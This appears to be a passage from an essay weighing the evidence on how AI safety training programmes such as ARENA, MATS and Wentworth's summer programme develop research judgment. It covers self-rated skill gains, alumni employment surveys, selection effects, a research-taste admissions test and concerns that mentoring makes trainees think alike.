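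The claim about feedback fits what psychologists have found about expertise and is the best supported of the training advice here, but it applies only to questions that a small experiment can answer. Wentworth thinks newcomers mature more slowly if they spend their time on the technical details of one approach and rarely ask whether it is the right one. Nanda would presumably reply that newcomers can't judge an approach until they know how experiments behave. Each may be right about a different kind of judgment, because a trainee who copies project ideas for six months gets a lot of practice at running experiments but almost none at choosing a problem.

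Some trainers have looked for quick feedback on planning. *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, a participant's account, describes an exercise with *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by moving words around. Players normally solve its puzzles by experimenting, but in the exercise they may only look at the puzzle and have to write a plan that solves it on the first attempt.

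The puzzle then shows whether the plan works, so nobody has to trust a mentor's opinion. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and Cope*, by someone who has run the exercise, connects it to plans for dealing with AI that rest on questionable assumptions. But people who learn to doubt their assumptions about a puzzle may not do the same with an alignment proposal, and neither account includes a test of this.

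### Three years saved in one summer

Wentworth made the boldest claim for any training programme. He thinks most newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work. In the summer of 2022, he took about a dozen people through a three-month programme that included three weeks of training. He estimated afterwards that it had saved the median participant about three of those five years.

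He called the estimate very tentative and subjective. He had informally compared the participants' project ideas with his impression of what people typically propose after three more years. He had also trained the participants himself, partly by teaching them to predict his objections, so their ideas might have come to look better to him without becoming more useful. He also thinks that people who have worked on related problems mature much faster, and a selective programme may have admitted several such people.

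Even so, the training would still be worthwhile if it saved each person three months instead of the estimated three years, because three months is several times the three weeks it takes.

When asked how another project could track progress, Wentworth suggested looking at how often people switch to a new problem or idea, since they usually do so after changing their minds. He added that this measure would stop working if people started trying to score well on it. A trainee who knows that mentors like to see changes of direction can easily switch problems without having changed their mind.

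### What the programmes report

ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches technical skills for AI safety, asked the 26 participants in its May and June 2026 session to rate their skills before and after. According to ARENA, their average self-rating rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10 in interpretability and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluating language models. They estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, rather than the speed.

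Self-ratings can rise because people feel more comfortable with a subject, but some of the questions were specific. Average confidence in building one kind of game-playing agent from scratch, for example, rose from 3.3 to 7.9. Only the participants judged their progress, and the reported comparison is with their own earlier answers. The survey also dealt mainly with technical skills, so it doesn't show whether anyone became better at choosing a problem. Six participants finished with full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began.

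MATS is larger and closer to a research apprenticeship. In its recruitment material, MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. These figures are for people who finished before 2025, according to another MATS announcement. LASR Labs, a similar programme in London, puts its own share at 90%. It also reports that NeurIPS accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 group, which is better evidence of research quality because outsiders made the decision. But conference reviewers are inconsistent, and they don't usually judge whether a paper will help make advanced AI safe.

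Employment figures like these depend on who answers. MATS's 2024 alumni survey had 72 responses, a response rate of 46%, and 78% of respondents were working on alignment. That is about 56 people out of roughly 157 surveyed. The true share would be about 36% if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, and about 90% if all of them did. It is probably between the two, but alumni who stayed in the field have more reason to reply, so 78% may be too high.

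Selection may matter even more. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places at MATS in summer 2026, and 571 applied to the latest ARENA course. Each programme accepts about one applicant in twenty, and many of the people accepted would have found work in AI safety anyway. None of these employment figures has a comparison group of similar people who didn't attend.

MATS may also help people's careers without improving their judgment. In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, 32 credited the programme with increasing their research or technical skill, the most common answer in the summary MATS published. But 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Some people gave more than one answer. The survey was voluntary, and MATS describes the results as an upper limit on the programme's effect.

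Mentors' ratings would come closer to measuring judgment, but they are hard to interpret. In a later analysis, MATS (2026) found that mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate that fellow highly on the others too, and a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation. The average rating barely changed across four groups of fellows. MATS has also asked mentors to rate fellows' research taste, but it left those ratings out of an impact report to keep it short.

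### A test of taste for applicants

MATS has tried to measure research taste in its admissions process. In 2026, 393 applicants took a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Mentors ranked 47% of those in the top test category as people they might take, compared with 12% of those in the bottom one. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher test score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

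A combined score for research experience, technical ability and soft skills predicted the rankings about as well as the taste test did. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the taste test seems to measure something that the combined score doesn't.

It is less clear that this is good judgment, because the test predicted whom mentors wanted, and nobody yet knows how those applicants' research will turn out. Mentors may also have used the test results when ranking applicants. Applicants whom MATS had flagged for cheating with AI had some of the highest scores, yet mentors ranked only 12% of them, which suggests mentors knew about the flags.

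The test doesn't show whether taste can be taught, but a version of it could help find out. MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list in 2026. It could give a new test to them and to the fellows who only just got in, once before the programme and once after. The markers wouldn't know who had attended. With 60 people in each group, this would reliably detect only a gain of about half a standard deviation or more. If Wentworth is right that a summer can save three years, the gain should be large enough to detect.

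### Whether training makes researchers think alike

Several people who replied to Wentworth's account of his programme worried that training passes on the mentors' mistakes. A newcomer who has got used to accepting a mentor's explanations of why each new idea won't work is unlikely to notice when an explanation is wrong. One commenter thought it was easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in conversation. Another expected the most talented students to compete for places on any prestigious fast track, leaving few people to discover such errors independently. A third believed that too many people had already trained themselves to imagine Yudkowsky's objections, and that this had probably harmed the field.

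Wentworth answered that he gives trainees very little direct feedback on their ideas because he doesn't want them to defer to him. He thinks people should do these exercises with peers whose judgment they will readily question, and should aim to find the holes in their own plans. He said he chose the image of an adviser on the shoulder to keep his views separate from the trainees' own.

As evidence, John Wentworth described several occasions when he told a participant that he disagreed with them, and the participant replied that their imagined John had said the same. The participant could evidently predict Wentworth's opinion without sharing it. Wentworth acknowledged that this was not quite direct evidence of independent thinking. People can also disagree with a mentor about particular ideas while adopting the mentor's view of which questions matter, and that would be much harder for either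 of them to notice.

Peer groups don't fully solve the problem, because peers may have read the same essays, and shared reading alone seems to have made Chen and colleagues' AI agents converge. Wentworth points out that he, Christiano and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant reached essentially the same research problem by very different routes, and takes this as a sign of its importance. He may be right, but he regards similarity among newcomers' ideas as a weakness, and it is no easier to show that the experts agreed independently than that the newcomers did.

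The low agreement in the TASTE study is slight evidence to the contrary, since it suggests that the field has not trained everyone to give the same verdicts. However, the proposals in that study all answered questions that somebody had already chosen, so it would not reveal a shared blind spot about which questions to ask.

Another response is to recruit people who think differently. In 2022 Adam Shimi ran Refine, a three-month incubator at the AI safety company Conjecture, for people with unusual ideas about alignment. He hoped they would develop new lines of research instead of joining existing ones. Refine ran only once, with a handful of participants and no comparison group, and Shimi wrote the retrospective himself, so it can't show whether unusual people produce more useful ideas or whether they stay original after learning the field's standard objections. A commenter on Wentworth's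 post suggested inviting a few senior researchers from other rigorous fields to alignment workshops, where they could question what everyone else takes for granted.

None of this tests the objection directly. A programme could test it by collecting trainees' proposals before and after the training and asking outsiders to sort them without knowing which were which. If the later proposals resembled one another and the mentor's work much more than the earlier ones did, the critics would have a good case. But some convergence would be healthy if it came from trainees giving up ideas with real flaws, so the outsiders would also have to check the reasons for each change.

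Until someone runs such a study, the practices differ most usefully in how soon they correct a learner and in who or what does the correcting:

| Practice | Time to feedback | Source of correction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder–breaker exercise, alone | Minutes to hours | The learner's own objections | Very weak: recommendations from people who use it |
| Alignment Game Tree | Hours to days | Peers | Very weak: one trainer's account and mixed reactions from participants |
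| Predicting a mentor's answer | Minutes | The mentor | Weak: mentors' experience, with no test of whether trainees' own judgment improves |
| Planning a puzzle before touching it | Within one session | The puzzle | Very weak: first-hand accounts, with no test on research |
| Small experiments and short projects | Hours to days | Experimental results | Moderate for judging experiments, because it fits research on expertise; very weak for choosing problems |
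| A technical course such as ARENA | Daily | Exercises and teaching staff | Weak to moderate for technical skill; none for taste |
| A full research project with a mentor | Months or longer | Results, the mentor and reviewers | Weak: good career outcomes, but strong selection and no comparison group |
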